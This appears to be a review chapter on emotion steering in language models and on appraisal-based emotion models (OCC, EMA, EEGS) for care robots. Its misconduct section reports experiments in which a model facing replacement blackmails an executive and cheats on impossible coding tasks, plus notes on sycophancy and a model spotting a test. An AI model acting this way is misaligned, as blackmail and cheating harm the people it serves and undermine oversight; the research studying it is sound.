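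The choice of layer matters just as much. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied how ten models infer a writer's emotion from a description of an event. They used 6,800 descriptions whose writers had named their emotion and rated the event on 23 appraisal variables, such as how pleasant it was and who was responsible. In all ten models, information about emotion consolidated around the middle layers. When the researchers copied activity in these layers from one description to another, the model often attributed the first writer's emotion to the second.

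They then steered the model with appraisals instead of emotions. For each appraisal variable, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the writer's rating from the model's activity, and used its coefficients as a direction. Since appraisals overlap, they removed from each direction the part it shared with the others. In layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B's 16 layers, pushing the model towards "someone else was responsible" made it answer "anger" more often, and pushing it the opposite way made it answer "guilt" more often. Pushing it towards pleasantness produced more "joy" and "pride" answers. The same method gave implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones.

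This fits the theory that emotions result from appraisals, but the experiment examined the emotion the model attributed to a writer, and that attribution need not affect the model's own conduct. Tak and colleagues also analysed only descriptions on which the model already agreed with the writer, and they acknowledge that appraisals within the model may accompany or result from emotions rather than cause them.

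### Desperation, calm and misconduct

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether steering changes what a model does as well as what it says. In one scenario, the model plays an office assistant that is about to be replaced and learns a compromising secret about the executive in charge. The researchers counted how often the model blackmailed the executive. In other tests, the model had to write code that met requirements no honest solution could satisfy, and it could either admit this or cheat.

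| Steering | Blackmail, one scenario | Cheating, one coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Desperate, +0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| Calm, −0.05 | 66% | 100% |
| Desperate, −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Calm, +0.05 | 0% | 0% |

Over seven coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the "desperate" direction at −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. With the "calm" direction, it fell from about 65% to 10% over the same range. Because these rates come from repeated trials of a single model, they show that one model's conduct can shift by degrees as the number changes, which the tests of the Emotion Weight Coefficient could not show. Each trial still ends in one act or another, but the strength of the direction changes how likely each act is.

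The blackmail figures come from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version identified the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. Steering might also produce behaviour that would never occur without it. But when Sofroniew and colleagues ran six variants of the scenario without steering, 50 times each, variants with more activity along the "desperate" direction tended to lead to more blackmail. The correlation was imperfect, and they expect many other factors to play a part.

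Steering towards desperation could make the model cheat while its written reasoning remained composed. Steering away from calm had more visible effects on the text, including capital letters, interrupted sentences and a question about whether the model was supposed to cheat. Someone who read only the text would have missed the influence of desperation, but measuring the model's internal activity could reveal it. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using such measurements to flag output that needs closer scrutiny. They also warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may teach it to conceal them, because the internal patterns could survive.

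### Reversals and side effects

Strengthening an emotion does not always produce more of the same behaviour. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered a model towards anger, blackmail became more common up to a strength of about 0.025, then declined. At 0.1, the model acted so enraged that it revealed the secret to the whole company and lost its leverage. Strong steering away from calm often had the same result. Revealing the secret does not count as blackmail, so the blackmail rate fell although the conduct was hardly better. A designer who tuned the strength of anger by that rate alone could mistake a more destructive setting for a safer one.

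An emotion's valence does not predict its effect either. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering away from nervousness increased it, apparently because the model expressed fewer moral reservations and confidently justified its plan. A design that suppressed every negative emotion would therefore remove hesitation as well as desperation.

Steering towards calm prevented blackmail in one test, but in tests where users made implausible claims, steering towards calm, happiness or love made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it put approval ahead of accuracy. When one user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely explained coincidence and selective memory, but with the "loving" direction at +0.1 it called the paintings a profound gift. Steering away from these emotions made the model harsher. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude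 that developers should aim for a balance of emotions, or try to separate sycophancy from emotion altogether.

Some side effects of steering are unrelated to morality. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the output of models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, but also caused Chinese text to appear in Qwen's answers and emoji in Gemma's.

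### Emotion steering in moral judgement

Vivid descriptions of suffering can make a model more likely to break a moral rule. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They then added details that left the choice and its consequences unchanged, such as the victims' terrified screams. Emotional details, explicit mention of the benefits and a personal tie to the victims each made nearly all the models more likely to choose the forbidden act, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people, emotional details had an effect of 10.5 percentage points.

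Sauter and Schirmer controlled the effect of emotional details in Llama 3.1 8B with a steering direction. They found this direction by subtracting the model's activity on each plain dilemma from its activity on the emotional version and averaging the differences. They tested strengths from −5 to 5 on 32 dilemmas that they had not used to find the direction. Positive strengths increased the effect, while negative strengths gradually removed and then reversed it. Steering lowered the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 percentage points.

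The direction may combine sensitivity to suffering with a general readiness to break rules. In their average, Sauter and Schirmer gave more weight to dilemmas in which the emotional details had made the model more willing to break the rule, and no weight to the others. A hospital that turned the direction down to stop distress from swaying a robot might also make the robot follow rules more rigidly in cases where distress plays no part.

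Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared steering a model with telling it what to feel. When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to feel even mild fear, the model refused every gamble, however favourable the odds. When the researchers instead added a fear direction to its activity, the model became more cautious but still responded to the size of the expected gain, and its caution increased smoothly with the strength of the added direction. The prompted model reasoned calmly about what a frightened person would choose, whereas the steered model's reasoning sounded frightened. This may help explain why a coefficient written into a prompt turns an emotion on or off instead of scaling it.

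In moral tasks, steering towards disgust made Qwen3-4B condemn acts more severely, though it still condemned harmful acts more than harmless ones. Steering towards anger led to harsher punishments. Both results agree with studies of people, although psychologists dispute how reliable the disgust effect is in humans. But steering towards anger made the model more generous to welfare recipients, whereas angry people give them less. Tak and colleagues suggest that their anger direction mixes anger at a person with moral outrage. They also found that stronger emotion, from either method, made the model's choices somewhat less consistent with the axioms of rational choice, such as the axiom that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

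Small models are even less predictable. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) calls emotion an "unstable control knob" because the same emotion shifted decisions in the direction expected of humans in some models and games but not in others. In an escalation game, several models shifted slightly in the opposite direction.

### Many directions instead of one weight

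These results count against using a single emotion weight. The strict equivalent of such a weight inside a language model would scale all the emotion directions together. But desperation increases blackmail and calm reduces it, so the effect of raising the weight would depend on which of them was stronger at the time. Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model with 35 emotions and measured its preferences among 64 activities using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough that the model would choose it about 77% of the time over an activity it had previously liked equally. Steering with "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points.

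The emotions also depend on partly different components of the model. Wang and colleagues identified the neurons and attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) that contribute most to each of six emotions. The neurons for different emotions overlapped by only about 6% on average, and the attention heads by about 45%. When the researchers stimulated these components directly, the model's replies had the intended tone in 99.65% of cases. Instructing the model to reply in that emotion worked almost as well, at 98.96%, so the method is mainly useful for showing where the emotions are produced.

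Two numbers, for valence and arousal, capture only part of how a model's emotion directions differ. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main axis of variation among the 171 emotion directions correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a similar valence axis in two small open models, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) combined several axes and recovered valence and arousal with correlations of 0.97 and 0.87. But the first two axes in Claude account for only 26% and 15% of the variation between emotions. The other 59% includes differences that matter for conduct, since anger and desperation are both negative and agitated but lead to different acts.

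Multiplying an emotion direction by a larger number usually increases its effect, at least over a moderate range, and a designer can measure the response and choose a setting. This supports the use of numerical weights. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for moral concerns. It steered 14 models along directions for five kinds of concern, and their answers to a moral questionnaire changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength. The models kept their general abilities up to a strength of 0.20. A designer could in principle adjust moral concerns and emotions in the same way, but would need a separate coefficient for each one and a separate calibration for each model.

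### What the directions represent

Researchers name a direction after the texts they used to find it, and the name may not describe what the direction does. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method of Sofroniew and colleagues cannot separate an emotion from the situations that usually go with it. Stories about desperate people tend to involve threats, deadlines and a lack of good options. The "desperate" direction might therefore represent that kind of situation rather than the emotion, and adding it might make the model act as if it had no honest way out. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that details of the stories may have affected their directions to some extent.

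If the critics are right, the steering strength measures how dire a situation the model represents, instead of how strongly the model reacts to it. The results of the misconduct experiments would still hold, because steering did change the model's behaviour. But the alarm that Sofroniew and colleagues propose would be less reliable, because it could miss features of a dangerous situation that are not closely linked to any human emotion.

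*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) built directions in three open models for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. As its title states, the paper found the two kinds of direction interchangeable. A direction labelled "compassion" may likewise not produce compassion, so a designer should compare its effects with those of other directions before relying on the label.

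None of this work establishes that a language model feels anything. Wang and colleagues ask in their title whether models "feel", but they test the tone of the replies. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether models experience anything and point out several differences from human emotion. A model has no racing heart or hormones. It also uses the same emotion directions for its own role in a conversation, for the user and for fictional characters, probably because it learned them by predicting what people in texts would do next.

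Human emotions also last. Someone who has just received terrible news remains sad while reading a cheerful sentence, and Silicon Coppélia imitates this by carrying part of its emotion forward. The directions in Claude mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a lasting emotional state. It did well on conversations they had constructed, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. They think the model may instead retrieve the relevant emotion from earlier text when needed, which would let it respond consistently without staying in one emotional state.

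## How appraisal models turn an event into an emotion

Appraisal models are meant to explain why an agent should be afraid or ashamed, whereas an emotion weight or a steering strength only sets how much influence the emotion has. Their designers hold that an emotion results from evaluating a situation, so they program the evaluation and derive the emotion from it. When the situation changes, the emotion changes without anyone adjusting a setting.

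The psychologist Andrew Ortony (2025), in *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions*, illustrates the idea with the 2022 football World Cup final, in which Argentina beat France on penalties. Both teams witnessed the same event, but the Argentinians felt joy because they saw it as achieving something they badly wanted, while the French felt disappointment because they saw it as failing to achieve it. The event alone can't explain the difference, and neither can general arousal, which was presumably high on both sides.

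On Ortony's account, an emotion has the same object as the evaluation that produces it. A program that derives guilt from an evaluation therefore has a record of what the guilt is about.

Appraisal theorists also claim that their theory applies in every domain. In *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis*, Gratch, Cheng and Marsella state the strong form of this claim: two situations produce the same emotional response if and only if the person appraises them the same way, however different they seem. If that is right, a designer can write one rule for guilt and use it in both a hospital and a kitchen.

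An appraisal model first uses the agent's picture of the situation to derive appraisal variables, such as how desirable an outcome is, how likely it is and who is responsible for it. It then derives emotions from those variables. Marsella, Gratch and Petta, in *Computational Models of Emotion*, recommend treating these stages as separate components, because many apparent differences between models then come down to a few design choices. Separating the stages also helps to locate mistakes. A robot that is angry with the wrong nurse may have a false belief about who did what, or a bad rule for anger.

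### The OCC model

Ortony, Clore and Collins published the most widely used account of the second stage in 1988 and updated it in *The cognitive structure of emotions* (2022). In their OCC model, emotions arise when people judge the consequences of events by their goals, the actions of agents by their standards, or objects by their attitudes. Winning a lottery brings joy because it serves the goal of becoming rich. Saving a child brings pride because it meets the standard that one should save lives. An old car inspires love because its owner finds it appealing.

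The model divides these responses into 22 types of emotion. An undesirable consequence causes fear while it is still a prospect and distress once it has happened. If a feared event does not happen, the person feels relief. Someone else's misfortune can cause pity or gloating. Blameworthy conduct causes shame when it is one's own and reproach when it is someone else's. People can also treat the conduct of those they identify with as their own, as when a mother is proud of her son's achievements.

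Some emotions are compounds. Anger is distress plus reproach, remorse is distress plus shame, and gratitude is joy plus admiration. Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer (2011), in *A formal model of emotion triggers*, translated the whole scheme into logic for BDI agents, programs organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. They point out that "plus" implies a connection between the two parts. A robot that is distressed by a power cut and disapproves of a rude visitor is angry with the visitor about the power cut only if it believes the visitor caused it.

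The model is popular with programmers partly because it is compact. *Modeling Induced Pleasure through Cognitive Appraisal Prediction via Multimodal Fusion* (2026) attributes the model's wide adoption to its having only eight appraisal variables, compared with 22 in a rival theory.

Not every evaluation produces an emotion. In Ortony's example, a person of modest means is indifferent when about to lose a one-dollar bet, but anxious when about to lose five hundred dollars. In the 1988 model, an evaluation had to push an "emotion potential" past a threshold, after which the potential became the emotion's intensity. Ortony now thinks this was a mistake, because crossing a threshold can't turn one quantity into another. The temperature of water is still a temperature after the water freezes. He prefers to call the underlying quantity personal significance, and says it almost never determines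 intensity alone.

### From a plan to an emotion

The OCC model specifies which evaluation goes with which emotion, but a program also has to carry out the evaluation. *EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) does this by building on automated planning. EMA, short for "Emotion and Adaptation", maintains a representation of past events, present facts and possible future actions, along with what the agents involved believe and intend. Each action has preconditions and effects, and the effects have probabilities. Each state of affairs has a utility, positive if the agent wants it and negative if the agent wants to avoid it.

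EMA then evaluates every relevant fact or prospect in this picture separately. Desirability comes from the utilities, including those of later states that the fact makes more or less likely. Likelihood comes from the probabilities in the plan. Causal attribution, or who deserves credit or blame, depends on who acted and can also take account of intention, foreknowledge and coercion. Controllability depends on whether the agent has an action available that would change the outcome. A short list of rules turns these variables into emotions:

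| Evaluation | Emotion |
|---|---|
| Unexpected | Surprise |
| Desirable and uncertain | Hope |
| Desirable and certain | Joy |
| Undesirable and uncertain | Fear |
| Undesirable and certain | Sadness |
| Undesirable, caused by another agent, and not beyond control | Anger |
| Undesirable for another agent and caused by oneself | Guilt |

An emotion's intensity depends on utility and probability. The intensity of a threat, for example, is the likelihood of the harm multiplied by the importance of the goal at risk.

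### One missed dose, three culprits

Suppose a care robot looks after a patient who needs heart medicine every evening. The delivery is late, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that the patient will go without it. The robot gives that outcome a utility of −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Both models produce fear because the outcome is undesirable and uncertain. In EMA, the intensity of the fear is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

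By midnight the patient has gone without the dose, although the robot can still ask the night doctor for a late one. The likelihood is now 1, so EMA replaces the fear with sadness at an intensity of 0.8. The OCC model replaces it with a form of distress called "fears-confirmed". Any further emotion depends on who was responsible:

| Cause of the missed dose | OCC model | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| A storm blocked the road | Distress | Sadness |
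| A nurse forgot to order it | Anger (distress plus reproach) | Sadness and anger |
| The robot forgot to order it | Remorse (distress plus shame) | Sadness and guilt |

The harm, its utility and its probability are the same in every row. If the robot assumes that the harm has the same utility for the patient as for itself, EMA's basic intensity is 0.8 in all three cases. A single score for how bad the outcome is would not distinguish them, even though the robot should respond differently to them and has a reason to apologise only in the last.

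In the OCC model, the strength of the anger should also depend on how blameworthy the nurse was. If the distress is 0.8 and the reproach 0.5, a designer who averages them gets anger of 0.65, and one who multiplies them gets 0.4. The theory includes a list of the variables that affect intensity but no formula for combining them, so the designer has to choose one.

The two models produce different emotions if the patient knowingly refused the dose. Under EMA's rules, the robot is angry with the patient, because the patient acted intentionally and foresaw the result. In the OCC model, anger also requires a blameworthy action. A robot whose standards include respect for informed refusal does not blame the patient, so it is distressed but not angry.

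### Coping and reappraisal

An emotion in EMA influences what the agent does next, and the result changes the agent's view of its situation, which it then appraises again. Marsella and Gratch take this cycle of appraisal, coping and reappraisal from the psychologists Craig Smith and Richard Lazarus. An agent with enough control acts on the world by making a plan, asking someone for help or, if it has harmed someone, making amends. An agent with little control tends to change its own attitudes instead. It may give up the goal, care less about it, shift the blame to someone else or engage in wishful thinking, which in EMA means lowering its estimate of the probability of a bad outcome.

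For instance, while the delivery is late, the robot could ask a nurse to fetch a dose from another ward. If that cuts the chance of a missed dose from 0.5 to 0.1, the robot's fear falls from 0.4 to 0.08. Wishful thinking could also lower the robot's estimate to 0.1. This would reduce its fear by the same amount but wouldn't help the patient.

Marsella and Gratch include such strategies because they want to model people, who do cope in these ways. In a moral machine, they would be a serious defect. EMA tends to shift responsibility when controllability is low, so a robot using it would tend to blame someone else when it could no longer repair the harm it had done. A designer who used EMA's emotions in a care robot would need to remove or restrict these strategies.

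Mood can also let an unrelated event affect how an EMA agent copes. The agent has many evaluations active at once and copes according to the strongest of those it has recently used. Before comparing their strengths, the program adds the agent's current mood, which combines all its emotions of each type. If the late delivery causes equal hope and fear, an unrelated fright elsewhere on the ward can make the robot act on the fear. Few hospitals would want this in a robot, although people show comparable effects, such as a hill seeming steeper when they hear sad music.

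Marsella and Gratch illustrated the whole cycle by modelling a real incident. Their laboratory was filming actors for a study of gestures and postures when a bird flew in, and one actor raised an umbrella against it. In the model, an unexpected sound surprises the simulated actor, who looks round, sees the bird approaching and infers that it may attack. The bird is too close to hit, so the threat seems uncontrollable and causes fear. The actor backs away, which happens to leave enough room to swing the umbrella. This gives the actor some control, so the fear turns to anger and the actor plans to strike.

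When the bird gets caught in the colleague's hair, the probability of an attack drops to zero and the possible injury to the bird becomes the main concern. The simulated actor goes to help, as the real one did, but EMA labels the emotion anger because the situation is undesirable and the actor can do something about it. In the video, the actor seems to feel something closer to concern for the bird. Marsella and Gratch say they could correct this by adding rules for emotions felt on another's behalf, such as pity, which the OCC model already includes.

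### Testing the intensity formulas

Designers have proposed several ways to calculate intensity from utility and probability. Gratch, Marsella, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*, grouped them into a few general forms and tested them on people playing a game. If *U* is how much a player wants to win and *P* is the chance of winning, the simplest versions for hope are:

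- expected utility: *U* × *P*
- expectation change: *U* × the latest increase in *P*
- additive: *U* + *P*
- threshold: *U* × *P*, but only once *P* reaches a set level

These formulas can make opposite predictions. Suppose *U* is 1 and the chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.9. Under expected utility, hope rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Under expectation change, it falls from 0.3 to 0.1 because the second improvement is smaller. Under the additive formula, a player who doesn't care about winning, with *U* at 0, would still have a hope of 0.9, which conflicts with Ortony's view that people have no emotions about things to which they are indifferent.

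Gratch and colleagues had people play Battleship, in which each player tries to sink the other's hidden ships. The opponent secretly worked for the researchers and used a hidden camera to control the sequence of hits and misses. Of the 101 players analysed, 53 won and 48 lost. At the start, middle and end of the game, players rated their emotions, their chance of winning and how much they wanted to win, each from 0 to 100. The researchers then divided the players into four groups by their initial desire to win and fitted each formula to the groups' average emotions.

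The two best formulas had the following fits, where 1 would be perfect:

| Formula | Joy | Sadness | Hope | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Additive | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Expectation change did worse than predicting the average intensity every time. In the best-fitting version of expected utility, hope and fear rose roughly in proportion to the probability of the outcome, but sadness rose with about the cube of the probability of losing. A 50% chance of losing therefore brought about an eighth of the sadness of a certain loss. This pattern for sadness falls between plain expected utility and EMA's rule that sadness begins only when the loss is certain.

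The published formula for fear seems to contain a misprint. It ends by adding 30.38, which would put every prediction above 30. Yet among players who were losing, average fear was 25.6 for those who most wanted to win and 3.6 for those who least wanted to win.

The result counts against several programs, but it has limits. Expectation change has predicted emotion well in studies of single gambles, where the outcome appears all at once. In a long game, it isn't clear which earlier moment the change should be measured from. Joy and sadness may also have only seemed to grow gradually, if players felt a small, complete joy or sorrow each time a ship sank. The formulas were fitted to group averages, so the figures don't show how well the formulas predict one person's emotions.

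The larger gap for moral machines is that the comparison covered only joy, sadness, hope and fear, so it cannot be used to determine how blame should affect the intensity of anger or guilt.

### Who supplies the evaluation

Critics object that the designer does much of the evaluating. To model the bird scene, Marsella and Gratch had to list the relevant facts and actions, decide how much the actor minded injury, and write a special rule to infer that the bird might attack. They also set each action's duration in milliseconds, and they acknowledge that this gave them considerable latitude to fit the video. *GAMYGDALA* (Popescu, Broekens and van Someren, 2013) presents an OCC-based engine for video games in which the developer defines each character's goals and marks how every event relates to them. The engine then works out the emotion, but the developer has already made the judgement that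 the emotion is supposed to express.

*Formalizing Cognitive Appraisal* points out that appraisal theories lack the detail a program needs, which makes it difficult to tell whether a program implements its theory correctly. Marsella, Gratch and Petta see the need for this detail as a benefit of programming. Psychologists often make an emotion depend on blame without explaining how a person decides who is to blame, but a programmer has to specify this. In EMA, the knowledge about birds and umbrellas is separate from the rules for emotions, so a designer can replace one without changing the other.

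Other designers have the agent compute or learn its own appraisals. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) gives six appraisals to agents that learn by trial and error, all calculated from quantities the agents already have. One is coping potential, which the paper defines as the fraction of known threats outside the agent's field of view. The designer doesn't have to write a story by hand but still has to choose the measure, and an agent could raise its coping potential by looking away from a threat. The survey *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) describes EIAEC, a framework that learns from an agent's experience how good or bad events are and which emotions follow.

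The rules that turn variables into emotions can also look arbitrary. One early program listed 22 variables that affect intensity without making clear how to use them, and a later one combined nine in a single equation. EEGS, which also uses appraised emotions to choose actions, has its own set of weights. But researchers can test such rules and reject some of them, as the Battleship study did. Marsella and Gratch took their original rule for anger from the OCC model and added controllability after comparing EMA with people's responses.

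### Fast emotions and moral standards

The psychologist Robert Zajonc objected in 1980 that some emotions seem too quick to involve any evaluation. In the video, the actor's eyebrows went up within about 30 to 60 milliseconds. Several theorists have responded by proposing separate fast and slow kinds of appraisal. Marsella and Gratch argue that appraisal is always fast and automatic, and that only the perception and reasoning behind the agent's picture of its situation can be slow. In their account, fear appears as soon as that picture includes a threat, whether the agent saw the threat or spent an hour deducing it.

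This makes the model simpler but hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute any delay to reasoning and any quick reaction to perception. Marsella and Gratch concede that all theories with several interacting processes, including their own, have this problem. They propose tying the model's timings to measured human reaction times.

A more serious weakness for a machine that makes moral choices is that EMA's rules for emotions include no moral standards. Guilt requires only that the agent caused something bad for someone else. EMA would therefore assign guilt to a robot that distressed a patient by rightly calling a doctor against the patient's wishes, but not to a robot that told a lie with no bad consequences.

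Ortony argues that standards differ in kind from goals. The wish that people tell the truth persists, unlike a goal, which disappears once someone achieves it. Sports fans may be embarrassed by their team's poor performance less because it lost than because they feel it ought to have played better. If a designer simply gave "I have lied" a negative utility, a lie would be just another undesirable event, which a large enough benefit could outweigh.

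The OCC model handles these cases better because shame and reproach depend on standards. However, it does not specify which standards a machine should have or what the machine should do when two of them conflict. Value-sensitive architectures address that problem by storing moral values explicitly.

### Language models as appraisers

A language model can evaluate an event from an ordinary description, so nobody has to write out the facts and actions in advance. In 2023, *An Appraisal-Based Chain-Of-Emotion Architecture for Affective Language Model Game Agents* added a step to a game character's prompt so that the model appraised the situation before replying. Players found the character more believable and emotionally intelligent.

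Later systems vary in how much of appraisal theory they keep. *Third-Person Appraisal Agent* (Hong, Sun and Chen, 2025) has one model infer a writer's emotion and another criticise the answer, and calls these phases primary and secondary appraisal. In psychology, though, secondary appraisal means judging one's ability to cope. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a crowd in which a model updates each person's valence and arousal from a description of what that person sees and hears. The median interval between updates was 3.5 seconds, and in that time a real actor had already fled from a bird and gone back to help it.

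*Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) keeps the evaluation separate from the emotion but expresses the evaluation in evidence-linked sentences instead of scores. Unlike a number, a sentence can state exactly what a nurse did wrong, but a program can't multiply a sentence by a probability.

*Sentipolis* (2026) addresses "emotional amnesia", the tendency of simulated characters to forget how they felt. It gives each character a lasting emotional state that changes at two speeds, a design partly modelled on EMA. Scores for emotional continuity roughly doubled, but scores for following social rules often stayed the same.

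Language models are good at judging whether an event is welcome, but less reliable at judging who caused it and what anyone can do about it. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 people's accounts of emotional events in their own lives, along with their reasoning, ratings on 22 appraisal items and emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five other people tried to infer the same things from the story alone. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated the appraisal ratings slightly more accurately than these readers did, with average errors of 0.365 and 0.357, compared with 0.389. All six models tested had the most difficulty with accountability, control and certainty.

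Only accountability separates sadness, anger and guilt in the missed-dose case. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) found that Llama 3's ratings of who was accountable did not differ significantly between emotions, and that o3, Gemma and Mistral still had difficulty linking particular emotions to the right kind of accountability. A robot that relied on one of these models could recognise that a missed dose was bad but blame the wrong person.

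Errors about control would also matter, because under EMA's coping rules an agent that underestimates its control moves from repairing harm towards resignation and excuses. *Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs* (Tak, 2025) reports that GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 predicted most appraisals well across 5,636 accounts in three languages, but were close to random on control and power. A second study found that the models appraised situations as an agreeable, emotionally competent person who feels powerless would.

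Newer models may be more accurate, but some differences from people have persisted. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared eight models with 72 people on 270 everyday scenarios, and the researchers have since extended it to models such as GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models' appraisals had the same broad pattern as people's, but the models treated cases of one emotion as more alike, and different emotions as further apart, than people did. They also agreed with one another more than groups of people did, and giving them different personas did not make the structure of their appraisals more human. Robots running on different models might therefore misjudge an unusual case of guilt in the same way.

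Asking a model to reason through the appraisal first does not reliably help. The models' appraisal ratings improved when Sun and colleagues gave them the person's own reasoning. But when the models generated their own reasoning, most became worse at predicting the intensity of emotions, and GPT-5.2's score for identifying negative emotions fell from about 0.63 to 0.53 out of 1. The models tended to use exaggerated emotional language in their reasoning, which may have made their predictions less accurate.

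A language model's written appraisal may also differ from the process that produced its answer. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts built on appraisal theory and presents the resulting explanations as rationales informed by that theory, without claiming that they describe the model's internal reasoning. In EMA, by contrast, an inspector can trace anger to a recorded attribution of blame and the rule that used it. A designer could keep this traceability by having a language model fill in the appraisal variables and fixed rules derive the emotion from them. The model might still attribute blame wrongly, but an inspector would know that the anger depended on that attribution.

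## Appraised emotions that govern a machine's conduct

An appraisal model derives an emotion from an event, but its designer still has to decide how the emotion affects the machine's conduct. If the emotion is one term in a weighted sum, other considerations can outweigh it. Designers have also proposed systems in which an emotion rules out options or determines which of several recommendations the machine follows. The last design can make the machine harder to predict, because a change in emotion can switch it to a very different course of action, whereas ruling out options only narrows what it might do.

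### Selecting an emotion by ethical standards

Appraisal often produces several emotions at once, and EMA acts on the strongest. Ojha, Vitale and Williams (2020), in *EEGS*, object that the strongest emotion may be the wrong one to show. Someone who sees a disliked colleague lose their job might feel joy at 0.9 and distress at 0.85, and would be wise to show the distress. Other programs blend the intensities into one, which makes the resulting emotion hard to name.

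EEGS (Ethical Emotion Generation System) derives up to ten emotions, largely following the OCC model, and then uses stored "ethical standards" to select one. The intensity of anger has two parts, one for how undesirable the event was and another for how blameworthy and unexpected the action was. Leaving aside signs and learned weights, the second part is *b*^(1 − *u*), where *b* is the blame and *u* the unexpectedness, both from 0 to 1. Blame of 0.25 contributes 0.25 if the action was fully expected, 0.5 if *u* is 0.5, and 1 if the action was a complete surprise, so a trivial offence that nobody could have expected contributes as much as a grave one.

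Each ethical standard specifies an emotion, who would express it, towards whom, and how strongly the robot approves or disapproves. In one example from the paper, the robot disapproves of showing anger to John itself (0.8) and of David doing so (0.5), but approves of Paul doing so (0.25). The Coefficient of Standard is the average of these values, with disapproval counted as negative:

Coefficient of Standard = (−0.8 + 0.25 − 0.5) / 3 = −0.35

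The program combines this with the strength of the emotion in two further steps:

Quantified Emotion = degree of valence × intensity

Coefficient of Ethics = Coefficient of Standard × size of the Quantified Emotion, ignoring its sign

Each type of emotion has a degree of valence, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Anger, for instance, is more negative than reproach. The robot shows the emotion with the highest Coefficient of Ethics.

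### An angry response and a forgiving one

Suppose John is a patient who has slapped a robot nurse and now apologises. The robot's anger persists, but the apology also produces appreciation, which has to serve as the forgiving response because EEGS has no emotion called forgiveness. Apart from the standards for anger, the figures here are invented:

| | Anger | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.8 | 0.5 |
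| Degree of valence | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Quantified Emotion | −0.72 | 0.30 |
| Coefficient of Standard | −0.35 | 0.50 |
| Coefficient of Ethics | −0.252 | 0.150 |

The robot shows appreciation, although anger is the stronger emotion. The result can change over time because the standards depend on how people behave. If John keeps mistreating the robot, its disapproval of showing him anger weakens and eventually turns into approval. With these figures, the robot would show anger once that approval passed 0.875.

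Ojha and colleagues include intensity in the formula so that an exceptional event can override the usual standards. In their example, a kind and respected person tries to stab your best friend, and anger is the right response. But the formula multiplies intensity by the Coefficient of Standard, so when that coefficient is negative, greater intensity lowers the result. If John's behaviour raised the intensity of the robot's anger from 0.8 to 1, anger's Coefficient of Ethics would fall from −0.252 to −0.315. The robot would become less likely to show anger as the provocation grew, unless the same event also changed its standards. Adding intensity to the Coefficient of Standard instead of multiplying them would have avoided this.

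### How EEGS performed

Ojha, Williams and Johnston (2017), in *The Essence of Ethical Reasoning in Robot-Emotion Processing*, simulated a robot nurse, Lily, who looks after Rose, a patient with dementia. A user played Rose three times, and each time the program chose Lily's emotion in a different way. The figures below are Quantified Emotions, so negative values mean negative emotions:

| Rose's action | Strongest emotion | Blended emotion | Ethical standards |
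|---|---|---|---|
| Shouts at Lily | 0.39 | 0.42 | −0.19 |
| Tries to slap Lily | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Blocks the door | −0.80 | −0.81 | −0.23 |
| Apologises | −0.60 | −0.58 | 0.31 |

With ethical standards, Lily's response to the slap was milder and turned positive after the apology, which Ojha and colleagues describe as forgiving. They conclude that the standards make a robot's emotions more socially acceptable, but nobody rated how acceptable the responses were. The researchers treated less negative responses as more acceptable, and by that measure the standards made Lily's response to the shouting less acceptable.

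In their other scenario, a boy insults, slaps and kicks a companion robot. Fourteen of the 15 values they report for this scenario are identical to those for Rose's first five actions. The boy's insults to the robot's favourite wrestler therefore score 0.52, the same as Rose's friendly greeting. They don't explain the match, so the second scenario adds little support.

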